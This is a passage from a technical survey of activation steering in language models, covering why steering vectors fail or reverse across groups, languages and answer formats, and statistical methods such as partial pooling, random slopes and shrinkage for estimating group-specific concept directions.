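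This is possible because steering depends only on the part of a vector that lies along the effect direction. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can each have a cosine as high as 0.73 with the same effect direction. So even if groups have different concept directions, they may not need different steering vectors.

### Vectors from different formats and languages

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested groups defined in advance. They presented seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For each combination of relation and format, they ran 50 prompts through four models. They computed function vectors by adding up the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect whether a model performs the task. For the same relation,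 function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers tested steering on prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of English-to-French translation. Models usually continued with French, and steering was meant to make them follow the first relation instead. The table shows the result for antonyms and the word "salty" in Llama-3.1-70B. Before steering, the model gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2% and the start of the French translation 49%. The last column gives results for concept vectors, which the researchers built from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same relation in every format.

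| Format the vector came from | Largest gain, function vector | Largest gain, concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (start of a French antonym), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

This result is for one word, but the pattern was similar elsewhere. Function vectors worked best when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

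The experiment shows that a vector can carry the format of the prompts it came from. It doesn't show that the model encodes antonyms differently in each format, because these vectors are average activations, not differences between prompts with and without the concept. In the report's notation, each vector estimates a_g + β_g, and the offset a_g seems to make up most of it. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, which suggests that about 90% of their squared length is common to the format. Even if the other 10% were identical in all formats, vectors from two formats with perpendicular offsets would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations would remove most of the offset and allow a fairer comparison.

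In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) compared steering vectors across languages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English followed by a mathematics problem in one of 12 other languages. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for English texts from the average for the same texts in that language, and added the resulting vector during the test. They also tried the vectors of the most and least similar languages, as well as random vectors, all scaled to the same length.

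| Vector added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The language's own | 65.9% |
| Nearest language's | 63.6% |
| Random | 62.4% |
| Farthest language's | 62.1% |

The nearest language's vector achieved about half the gain of the language's own vector, while the farthest language's vector did no better than a random one. Part of the gain from random vectors may come from tuning, because the researchers used validation questions to choose the layer, strength and token positions for each case.

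The differences between vectors are small. The percentages imply 84 test questions per language, so the gap between a language's own vector and the nearest one is 23 questions out of about 1,000. For Basque, the Swahili vector lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 29.8%, a loss of only two questions. The benefit of a language's own vector over no steering is better established. It averaged 5.3 points across three random seeds, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.8.

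These vectors are differences between offsets, a_g − a_English, so they can't show whether a concept such as harm has a different direction in each language. A direct test would compute β_g from balanced data for each group, scale the vectors to equal length and apply each one to held-out inputs from every group. The truth experiments in the previous section came closest to this, but they steered with classifier weights.

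### Letters instead of meanings

Anti-steering on multiple-choice questions may come more from the letters than from the concept. Suppose a vector raises the intended answer by c and also raises A relative to B by b, whatever the letters stand for. Its effect is c + b when A is the intended answer and c − b when B is. If b is greater than c, the vector anti-steers every question with B as the intended answer. With a little added variation, the effects form two clusters like those Tan and colleagues observed. Randomising the letters, as they did, doesn't rule this out, because later layers can still turn a push towards the behaviour into a push towards a letter.

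Gao and colleagues measured how much of a steering effect follows the answer letters rather than their meanings. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected, and extracted vectors from prompts in which these labels were always A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, the vectors raised the log-probability of the intended answer relative to the alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under the five other assignments, the vectors still shifted the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13. They shifted the intended meanings by between −0.97 and 2.18, with the shift in the wrong direction for two of the five assignments.

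The letter effect almost disappeared when the researchers took the activations from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. It also varied by model and task, so letters are a serious rival explanation in some cases but not all. In a larger NormBank test that also varied the symbols and their order, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the average over four models followed the meaning under all five reassignments.

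Swapping the letters on the same question distinguishes the two explanations. If the letters cause the reversal, the swap changes the sign of the effect. If the cause is a different concept direction for some group of questions, such as medical ones, that group stays anti-steered under both assignments.

Open-ended answers provide another check because they have no option letters. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for three behaviours to two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on open-ended ones. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended answers but not in multiple-choice ones. Anti-steering rates from multiple-choice tests may therefore poorly predict how often steering backfires in ordinary use.

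### The wrong strength or the wrong sign

A vector can also fail because the push is too weak or too strong. If the model already gives the intended answer with near certainty, the vector can't raise that answer's probability much, so the effect is small but not negative. A push that is too strong can reverse the effect. For example, if a push of size α changes the score by α − 1.5α², a push of 0.25 raises the score by about 0.16, but a push of 1 lowers it by 0.5.

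Braun and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a single strength of 1, so some of their anti-steered questions might have moved the right way at a lower strength. Tan and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem. Their multiples are symmetric around zero, so the squared term doesn't affect the fitted slope, which would be +1 in this example. They also found many negative slopes, which suggests that excessive strength isn't the main cause of anti-steering.

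Researchers sometimes call prompts "anti-steerable" when the vector is too weak to shift them, which is a different problem from shifting them the wrong way. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the term for about a quarter of its test prompts because their logits hardly moved at normal strengths. A strength of 8 shifted almost all prompts, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

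*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by type and classifies 30–90% of them as "wrong direction", meaning that the prompt's activation has a negative projection on the steering vector. This label depends on where the activation starts rather than how the model responds to steering. A group whose offset has a strongly negative projection would therefore get this label even if steering moved all its prompts the right way, but not far enough to change the top answer.

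Measuring how each input responds to small pushes in both directions would show whether excessive strength causes the reversals. If it is the only cause, the slope of the response at zero strength is positive in every group, and reversals appear only at larger strengths. If a group's slope at zero is negative, its effect direction opposes the vector, and any small positive push will have the opposite of the intended effect. The layer matters too, since Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer and strength differ by concept.

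If most inputs move the wrong way, the vector may only need the opposite sign. Torop and colleagues used steering's effect on later heads to predict which of their attention-head vectors were reversed, without generating any text. Flipping the sign of those vectors improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. In a mixed population, a flip only changes which inputs the vector anti-steers, so flipping one that anti-steers 30% of inputs would leave about 70% anti-steered.

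### Answers that were already likelier

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that many supposed concept directions reflect the probability the model assigns to an answer. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. Under this hypothesis, steering along such a direction favours whichever answer already had more mass. A vector that makes the model more decisive would do this, for example by multiplying the log ratio of two answers' masses by 1.2. If the log ratio of the correct answer to the incorrect one is 2 on one question and −2 on another, steering changes these to 2.4 and −2.4. The same vector then helps on the first question and hurts on the second, even if both have the same topic, language and format.

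Yu and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-4B-PT with BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and SafetyBench, a set about safety. They made one vector per dataset by averaging the activation differences between correct and wrong answers over 100 BBQ questions and 300 SafetyBench questions. They then applied each vector to new questions. Before steering, the model favoured the correct answer on half of these and the wrong answer on the other half (100 of each for BBQ and 300 of each for SafetyBench). On both datasets, at strengths up to 0.10, the answer the model initially favoured gained more, whether it was correct or wrong.

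The design makes this result less surprising. The model already favoured the correct answer in every question used to build the vectors, so the vectors could represent either correctness or likelihood. The same kind of confounding produces composition effects. Tan and colleagues did not select their training questions this way, so their vectors may not behave like these.

Another experiment built vectors from questions where the model favoured the wrong answer. These vectors were defined as correct minus wrong, like those from questions where it favoured the correct answer, but the two sets pointed in roughly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. This is slope heterogeneity, with groups defined by the model's initial preference. If the two directions are also nearly opposite in the full space, no single correctness vector would work well for both groups. But projecting onto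 the two main axes of variation can exaggerate the opposition, so the cosine in the full space would be better evidence.

Evidence also suggests that likelihood is only part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's solutions to school mathematics problems. A probe trained only on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong still picked a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for a probe trained on problems where the most common answer was correct. If the first probe had learned only to prefer unlikely answers, it should have done badly wherever the model was usually right. On three multiple-choice datasets, however, probes trained this way did worse than choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token.

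One can test whether initial preference or different group directions explain the reversals by comparing inputs from different groups that start with the same log ratio between the answers. The vector should affect these matched inputs alike if initial preference is the explanation, but a difference should remain if the groups have different directions. Matching is necessary because groups often differ in their initial preferences. For example, a model may start out inclined to refuse plain harmful requests and to answer role-play ones, in which case both explanations predict that a refusal vector fails on role-play.

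One can also change the initial preference on the same question, for instance with an instruction, and apply the same vector again. Tan and colleagues did something similar when they applied vectors from ordinary prompts to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors mostly kept working, and steerability under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This is evidence against the answer-mass account for these datasets if the instructions reversed many of the initial preferences. But the vectors transferred somewhat worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, as the account predicts, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46.

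## How would partial pooling and random slopes estimate group directions?

If a concept's direction varies by group, a researcher would want to estimate it separately for each group, but many groups have too few examples. Statisticians face the same problem with schools, hospitals and voting districts, and they use data from all the groups to improve each group's estimate.

*Mixed-Effects Transformers for Hierarchical Adaptation* (White, Goodman and Hawkins, 2022) describes three ways to fit grouped data. Complete pooling fits one set of parameters to all the data, as the pooled direction does. No pooling fits each group separately, which here gives β̂_g, the difference in means from group g's own examples (the hat marks an estimate). Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average over groups, further when the group has less data and hardly at all when it has a lot. Statisticians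 call this shrinkage.

### Removing the offsets first

The offsets must be handled separately because they cause the composition effect. The simplest way is to compute a difference in means within each group and average the differences. The offsets cancel in every difference, so the composition effect is exactly zero however unbalanced the labels are. This method requires group labels on the training data but not at run time, and it still produces a single vector.

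One can get the same kind of average by subtracting each group's label-balanced mean (the midpoint between its harmful and harmless averages) from its activations, then computing the pooled direction. In the running example, where role-play makes up 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, this gives (1.5, 0.5), the same as balanced data, compared with (1.2, 2.6) without centring. Subtracting each group's ordinary mean instead gives (0.96, 0.32), which has the right direction but is 36% too short. The ordinary mean of a mostly harmful group includes most of the shift due to harm, so subtracting it removes part of the concept.

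Economists would use a fixed-effects regression, which predicts each coordinate of h from the label y and a separate constant for each group. Its slope on y is an average of the β̂_g weighted by N_g π_g(1 − π_g), where N_g is the number of examples in the group and π_g is the share of them that are positive. A group of 100 examples gets a weight of 25 if half are positive, 4.75 if five are positive, and zero if all are positive, because there are no negative examples to compare them with.

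The economist Yair Mundlak showed in 1978 that one can get the same slope without a constant for each group, by adding each group's share of positives as a predictor:

h = c + yβ_W + π_g γ + random group offset + noise

β_W is the slope within groups, and γ is the slope between groups minus the slope within them. In the earlier reversal example, the first coordinate rises by 1 within each group but falls by 4 between groups, so β_W is 1 and γ is −5. If γ is far from zero, the pooled direction will have a composition effect when the labels are unbalanced. Leaving out the π_g term means assuming that the offsets are unrelated to the labels. If most role-play prompts in the data are harmful, that assumption is false and part of the composition effect returns, especially when the groups are small.

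None of these methods deals with slope heterogeneity, since they all return an average slope.

### Random slopes for vectors

A random-slope model treats the groups' slopes as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix T:

β_g = μ + d_g, where d_g has covariance T

β̂_g = β_g + e_g, where e_g has covariance S/n_g

The deviation d_g is the real difference between group g and the average group. The error e_g is noise, S is the noise covariance of a single matched pair, and n_g is the number of pairs in group g.

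Suppose for now that we know μ, T and S. We want the matrix W for which μ + W(β̂_g − μ) is closest to β_g on average. Since β̂_g − μ equals d_g + e_g, the error of this estimate is W(d_g + e_g) − d_g. The best W makes the error uncorrelated with d_g + e_g, because any remaining correlation would let us improve the estimate by adjusting W. The deviation and the noise are independent, so d_g + e_g has covariance T + S/n_g, and its covariance with d_g is T. The condition is therefore W(T + S/n_g) = T, which gives

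estimate of β_g = μ + T(T + S/n_g)⁻¹(β̂_g − μ)

This is the best linear estimate whatever the shape of the distributions. If they are normal, it is also the mean of β_g given the data.

If T and S are proportional to each other, the matrix reduces to one number, the weight on the group's own data:

w_g = τ²/(τ² + s²/n_g)

where τ² is the variance between groups and s² the noise variance of one pair, both summed over all dimensions. With the noise variance of 20 from the earlier example and a between-group variance of 0.5, the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, at 20 pairs and 0.93 at 500. It reaches one half at 40 pairs, where the noise variance equals the variance between groups.

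The table shows how close each method comes to the group's true direction. It assumes that μ is known and has a squared length of 0.5, so the true slopes have an average squared length of 1 and the cosine between any two is about 0.5.

| Pairs in the group | Weight on own data | Cosine, no pooling | Cosine, complete pooling | Cosine, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
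| 20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Partial pooling helps most when the group's own estimate and the shared mean are about equally accurate. With 500 pairs from the group, the researcher may as well use the group's own estimate.

The matrix version can do better by giving different directions different weights. Suppose there are two coordinates, with between-group variances of 0.4 and 0.1 and noise variances of 0.1 and 0.9 at 20 pairs. The totals are still 0.5 and 1, but the weights are 0.8 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second. The expected squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.33 for a single weight.

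Published figures allow rough estimates of the weights for real concepts. In the stories that Scherbakov and colleagues generated, the corrected cosine between one language's direction and the other languages' direction was 0.96 to 0.97. This implies a between-language variance of about 0.06 if μ has length 1. With their noise of about 2.8 per pair, a language's own data would get a weight of 0.5 at roughly 50 stories per pole and 0.8 at 200. In Robertson and colleagues' data, each question is a group with five activation differences. The variation per degree of freedom was four times as large for questions as for the interaction, so the weight is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A vector tailored to one question would therefore rely mostly on that question's own five differences. They did not test a vector of this kind. Both calculations use averages over many concepts, so the weight for a particular concept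 could be quite different.

### Estimating the variance between groups

In practice, the researcher has to estimate μ and T too. The natural estimate of μ is the average of the β̂_g, written μ̂. The estimated slopes vary around it both because the groups differ and because of noise, so the method of moments subtracts the noise:

τ̂² = Σ|β̂_g − μ̂|²/(G − 1) − average of s²/n_g

where G is the number of groups and s² comes from the scatter of the pairs within each group. If the estimates have a variance of 1.5 and the noise accounts for 1, then τ̂² is 0.5. If the result is negative, one sets it to zero, which gives complete pooling. Split halves offer a check that needs no noise correction, like the earlier one for two groups. One computes each group's deviation from the average separately in two halves of the data, takes the dot product of the two deviations, adds these up over the groups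 and divides by G − 1.

τ̂² is more accurate when the variation between groups is spread over more dimensions. With ten groups and normally distributed variation in a single dimension, the variance of 1.5 would have a standard error of 0.71, larger than the 0.5 we are trying to measure. If the same total variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the standard error would fall to 0.07.

Ten groups are far too few to estimate the whole matrix T, which has 8.4 million distinct entries in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The groups' deviations from their mean span at most nine dimensions, so the estimated matrix would show no variation in the other 4,087, and the formula would discard each group's own data in those dimensions.

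The single-weight version avoids this by assuming that groups differ along the same directions as individual examples. When that is false, it keeps too much noise in some directions and removes real differences in others. A low-rank version assumes that groups differ along only a few directions, perhaps three, and shrinks them completely to the mean in all others. This could suit a concept that varies along a single axis, such as formality, but the researcher has to find that axis from the same few noisy slopes.

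*Empirical-Bayes spectral partial pooling across related tasks* (Mauri, 2026) applies a similar idea to principal components, the main directions along which data vary. The method moves each group's components towards a common set, with a separate weight for each component in each group. In simulations and on gene-expression data from several studies, it was more accurate than separate estimation, complete pooling or forcing all groups into one shared subspace. Mauri first aligns the components, because their signs are arbitrary and their order may differ between groups. A difference in means doesn't need this step because the labels fix its sign.

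An adaptation of the method should set the weights differently. Mauri estimates the variance between groups from each group's squared distance to the common set without subtracting the noise in that distance. Under the paper's own regression model, identical groups would therefore get a weight of about one half on their own data, when the right weight is zero.

### James–Stein and many means at once

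Shrinkage can help even without the assumption that the slopes come from a common distribution. James and Stein proved this in 1961 for a vector x that equals an unknown vector θ plus independent bell-shaped noise of variance σ² in each of D coordinates. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, give the formula:

estimate of θ = (1 − (D − 2)σ²/|x|²) x

If D is at least 3, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected squared error than x itself, whatever θ is, and this also holds when shrinking towards any other fixed point. For group directions, x is a group's estimated slope β̂_g and the fixed point is μ. In the example with 20 pairs, the total noise Dσ² is 1 and the squared distance |β̂_g − μ|² is about 1.5, so the weight on the group's own slope is about 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. This estimates the random-slope model's weight from a single group's vector.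 *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) presents James–Stein as the random-effects formula with estimated variances plugged in.

The noise in activations is not equal in all directions. *Multi-Task Averaging* (Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik, 2011) describes a version of the guarantee for unequal noise, which replaces D with an effective dimension, the total noise variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If half of the noise variance lies along one direction, the effective dimension is only 2 and the guarantee no longer holds, even with thousands of coordinates.

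The guarantee also covers only the sum of squared errors, so the error of any single quantity can increase, as *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) points out. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, saw this in simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments, where each group had received a different version of a message. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by about 15% on average. It helped with as few as three groups, and ten were enough for most of the gain. Estimates improved for between 85% and 90% of the groups but got worse for some groups with extreme effects. In steering, a group with an extreme effect may be the one that most needs its own vector.

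*Estimation of Multiple Mean Vectors in High Dimension* (Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald, 2024) studies a setting closer to group directions, with many mean vectors and no assumption that they lie around a common centre. For each group, the method finds neighbours, which are groups whose true means appear close relative to the noise in the group's own estimate, and averages their estimates with the group's own. If the squared distance from the group's true mean to each neighbour's is at most t times the group's own expected squared error, the method can at best guarantee to reduce that error to a fraction t/(1 + t) of its original value.

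In the running numbers, two groups' slopes have a squared distance of 1, and the expected squared error at 20 pairs is also 1, so t is 1. With ten groups of this size, Blanchard and colleagues' bound is 0.53. The random-slope formula with an estimated μ gives 0.40 because it assumes that the other groups lie on all sides of the target, so their differences partly cancel, whereas the bound allows for neighbours that all lie on the same side. At 500 pairs t is 25, and the guaranteed error is at least 0.96 of the original, so neighbours hardly help. They also prove that, as the effective dimension grows, the method approaches what knowing the true neighbours would achieve, because distances between means become easier to measure relative to the noise.

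### A group with no data

A new group has no data, so the weight on its own data is zero and the best guess for its slope is μ. Under the model, if μ is known, the expected squared distance between this guess and the group's slope is τ², or 0.5 in the example. Estimating μ from ten groups of 20 pairs adds (0.5 + 1)/10, which raises the expected squared distance to 0.65 and lowers the expected cosine between the guess and the slope from 0.71 to about 0.62.

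The risk that the guess points the wrong way depends on how much the groups' slopes vary along μ. A new group's score, which is its slope projected onto the unit vector along μ, averages 0.71. If the variance of 0.5 is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the score has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a reversal is practically impossible. If all of the variance lies along μ, the standard deviation is 0.71 and 16% of new groups would have a negative score. One can estimate this risk by projecting each known group's slope onto the average of the others and correcting the spread of the scores for noise. With ten groups, uncertainty in the mean and the spread would raise the 16% to about 18%.

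Known features of a group can improve the estimate of its direction. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on test scores instead of activations, fitting a hierarchical model to the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. The model has a random effect for each language and a random slope that lets the effect of splitting words into more tokens vary between language models. Language features such as script, family and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. The typical error in predicting a language's effect therefore falls from 7.8 accuracy points to about 3.6 on understanding, and from 8.8 to about 2.5 on reasoning. A version for directions would replace μ with a prediction from the group's features. Each feature adds a whole vector of coefficients,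 so with ten groups one could fit one or two features at most.

### Evidence from related problems

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of partial pooling on steering vectors. Other research on language models does use shrinkage. *HARP* (2026) uses the formula for w_g when choosing finetuning data, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) uses a James–Stein-style average in reinforcement learning.

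Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) come closest to partial pooling of group directions in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They studied a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and treated each person as a group. They modeled each person's direction in the model's activations as a population direction plus a personal deviation, and penalized large deviations. This penalty has much the same effect as assuming the deviations are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero.

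On a dataset with 200 people and a median of 225 preference pairs each, removing all personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the noise. For 60 new people, the researchers kept the population direction fixed and learned only the deviation. Adding the learned deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five pairs per person and brought no gain with 50. A well-chosen weight on the deviation would have been close to zero at five pairs, so the penalty was probably too weak for so little data.

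The method can find personal directions when people differ greatly. In one set of invented people, many with opposite preferences, personal directions were 91% accurate and a single shared direction was 52% accurate. For the real people, complete pooling was as good as partial pooling. They may have nearly the same direction, or their differences may be too small to detect with this much data or lie outside the low-dimensional basis that everyone shares.

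White and colleagues got a more favourable result with prefixes, which are learned vectors placed before a language model's input. They trained a prefix for each of ten categories of product reviews, penalizing each one's distance from a shared prefix. The table gives the log perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Method | Categories seen in training | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prefix | 3.79 | 3.84 |
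| Separate prefixes | 3.68 | 3.97 |
| Partial pooling | 3.61 | 3.78 |

Partial pooling also did best on Reddit posts and film dialogue, but for new categories in those datasets its lead over the shared prefix was within the margin of error. These results show that partial pooling can work for vectors that control a language model, though a prefix, unlike a difference in means, is trained to improve predictions.

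*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests a different change to the averaging, replacing the ordinary mean used to compute steering vectors with a robust mean that limits the influence of outliers. With random corruption, the robust mean recovered the clean vector until about 40% of the data was bad. When the bad examples all expressed some other behaviour, the results were mixed, and in one case the robust vector ended up closer to that behaviour than the ordinary one did. A minority group with its own slope also looks like a coherent set of outliers, so a robust mean may discard the group or be pulled toward it, and can't replace a model of the groups.

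### Regressions on steering outcomes

One can also use random slopes to analyse what a finished steering vector does. This is a separate use of the same statistics, and it needs no activations. Suppose researchers apply one vector at several strengths α to questions from several groups, each in several prompt templates. A mixed-effects regression for the behaviour score s, such as the log-odds of refusing, is

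s = b₀ + u_g + u_p + u_q + α(b₁ + v_g + v_p + v_q) + noise

The u terms let the unsteered score vary by group g, prompt template p and question q. The average effect of one unit of steering is b₁, and the v terms let that effect vary by group, template and question too. A group with b₁ + v_g below zero is anti-steered on average. Later layers also affect how the score responds to steering, so v_g does not measure β_g.

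The regression shows how much of the variation behind anti-steering comes from groups, templates and questions. Suppose b₁ is 1 and the v terms have standard deviations of 0.5 for groups, 0.3 for templates and 1 for questions. Then 19% of individual cases are anti-steered, but only 2% of groups are anti-steered on average. If the standard deviations for groups and questions are swapped, 19% of individual cases are still anti-steered, but 16% of groups are anti-steered on average. Separate vectors for each group could help a lot in the second situation but very little in the first.

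Published analyses of steering have mostly left out the v terms. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) both fit a mixed model with a random intercept for each item and one common slope for steering strength. If the slopes vary between items, such a model treats repeated measurements of one item as independent evidence about the average slope. With 11 strengths per item, the standard error can be too small by a factor of up to √11, or about 3.3. The moral-judgment study avoids this by resampling whole scenarios for its confidence intervals, but its model still can't be used to identify which scenarios respond the wrong way.

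The relationship between steering strength and effect may also not be a straight line. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering a model in ordinary chat with steering the same model as a tool-using agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another, so a ratio of slopes would depend on the strengths tested. S-shaped curves fit the results better. Their upper limits were nearly the same in both settings, but the midpoint, the strength needed for half the maximum effect, rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 for the agent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for one of the behaviours. Across five models, sampling noise accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this shift, measured on a log scale. A regression for such data should therefore let the midpoint vary by group.

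Partial pooling of curves is worthwhile only when each group has few measurements. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits four parameters separately for each combination of dataset and model. Each combination has 29 steering strengths and 25 different counts of worked examples, so there is little need to pool.

### When shrinkage could mislead

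Two or three groups give little information about how much groups vary, and software often fails to fit the random slopes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people using personalised language models, kept random slopes only where the model converged. Dropping them means assuming that the slopes don't vary, so it is safer to try several plausible values of the slope variance τ² and see whether the conclusions change.

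With only two groups, one can shrink the small group's estimated slope towards the large group's. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) gives a condition under which this should beat shrinking towards zero. For a Thai and an English slope of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 and the usual noise variance of 20, the condition requires at least 34 English pairs. If the cosine is 0.5 or lower, no amount of English data is enough.

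A common mean is a poor target for shrinkage if the slopes form separate clusters, because the mean may lie between the clusters and resemble none of them. Srinath and Venkataramanan show that the gain from shrinking to a single mean fades as two clusters move apart, and they propose shrinking towards a centre for each cluster. Suppose ten groups with 20 pairs each form two equal clusters, and differences between the clusters account for 0.45 of the slopes' total variance of 0.50. The expected squared error is about 0.40 with a single estimated mean and 0.24 with a mean estimated separately for each cluster of five groups. The researcher first has to identify the clusters from noisy slopes, which is feasible if the noise is spread over many dimensions.

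The model assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the activations we have no reason to expect one group's slope to be closer to μ than another's. But we often know something about the groups in advance. For example, the slope for Portuguese should be closer to the slope for Spanish than to the slope for Thai, and *Multi-Task Averaging* allows for this with a similarity score for each pair of groups. How common a group is in the training data may also matter. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) trained GPT-2 on an artificial language and found that its predictions in rare contexts were closer to the average of similar contexts, much as in a hierarchical regression. If concept directions behave the same way, rare languages have slopes nearer to μ than common ones, and a single T is wrong for both.

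Shrinkage changes a vector's length as well as its angle. In the example with 20 pairs, the true slope has length 1, the group's own estimate has length 1.41 because of noise, and the partially pooled estimate has length 0.82. If each is added at the same α, the partially pooled vector shifts the activations much less. Partial pooling also gives a small group a weaker shift than a large one merely because the small group has less data. Comparisons between methods should therefore use vectors of equal length, or each method's best result at the same level of side effects.

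Partial pooling can reduce the total squared error of a group's estimated direction and still make it worse for steering. The first-order effect of a steering vector depends only on its component along the effect direction, and shrinkage does not guarantee a better estimate of any single component. Suppose the group deviates from μ by a vector of length 0.71, and the later layers respond only to the direction of that deviation. With 20 pairs and noise spread over 1,000 dimensions, the group's own estimate of this component is off by only about 0.03. Partial pooling shrinks the component to a third of its true size, an error of 0.47, even though the total squared error falls from 1 to 0.33. At equal length, the group's own estimate would steer 1.7 times as strongly as the partially pooled one. If the later layers respond only to μ instead, the partially pooled estimate would steer 1.7 times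 as strongly as the group's own.

A small change to a vector can also have a large effect. Azizi and colleagues removed the component of each steering vector along which the model's behaviour curves most sharply. The new vector was close to the old one in squared error, with a cosine above 0.974 and a length usually less than 3% shorter, but the curvature along it was typically a quarter as large.

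## Do methods that combine shared and group-specific directions work better?

No one has tested partial pooling of concept directions, but researchers have tried other ways to combine what groups share with what is specific to each. CARE (context-aided representation extraction), from Karlekar and colleagues, is the most direct attempt because it uses group labels in training. Other methods find groups by clustering the activations.

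### A shared direction plus a residual

CARE learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each group g, a residual r_g at right angles to w₀. All these vectors have length one. For a prompt from group g with activation h, the predicted probability that the concept is present is

σ(w₀·h + r_g·h + b)

where the constant b is the same for all groups. If the group is unknown at run time, one drops the residual and uses w₀·h with a constant of its own. Steering offers the same choice between w₀ alone (the shared mode) and w₀ together with r_g (the combined mode).

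The main training objective, the joint loss, measures how far the combined predictions are from the labels. CARE averages it within each group and then over groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. An optional second loss requires each residual to predict the label by itself, which keeps the residuals from becoming uninformative. One can also add a penalty that favours shared directions that work equally well in every group. Karlekar and colleagues tried three such penalties from research on distribution shift:

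- V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises the variance of the groups' losses.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises a direction if rescaling its scores would lower the loss in some group.
- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The version in CARE penalises the gap between that loss and the average.

A theorem in the paper shows that the first two losses, with suitable weights, can recover the true shared and group-specific parts. It assumes that the group-specific part of every slope is longer than the shared part and perpendicular to it. It also assumes that the midpoint between the two classes is the same in every group. This rules out the composition effect, which the experiments are mostly about.

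### How well CARE did

Karlekar and colleagues studied three concepts: grammatical number, the harmfulness of requests, and the toxicity of statements about eight demographic groups. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3B, in ten combinations of task, model and layer. For number and harmfulness, the group predicted the label in 95% of the training examples, and the test sets had the same, a balanced or a reversed mix. For toxicity, 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% about each of the other seven groups, and the test sets changed these proportions. The researchers chose all settings on validation data with the same mix as the training data, so the shifted test sets did not influence the choice.

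One of CARE's two modes was significantly the best probe in 28 of the 30 settings. Having two modes gave CARE two chances to rank first, but this made little difference because the shared mode alone beat every rival method in 26 settings.

To measure steering, the researchers pushed the model towards the opposite label and compared the likelihoods of the original and opposite continuations. One of CARE's modes had the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 settings, and the pooled difference in means was strongest in the other 11. In four of the 19, the original continuation remained more likely than the opposite one after the intervention.

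The comparison also favours the combined mode, which accounts for 17 of the 19 wins. For refusal and toxicity, it pushes the activation in two perpendicular directions, each at full strength, so its total push is √2 (about 1.4) times as long as a single-direction method's. For number, it replaces two coordinates of the activation where the other methods replace one. The researchers used the same strength for all methods within a task and model, and did not compare them at equal side effects. When the models wrote freely, the difference in means raised the share of toxic continuations in GPT-2 from about 20% to over 90%, while CARE reached less than 60%. In Ministral-3B, the combined mode did slightly better, with 50% against 45%.

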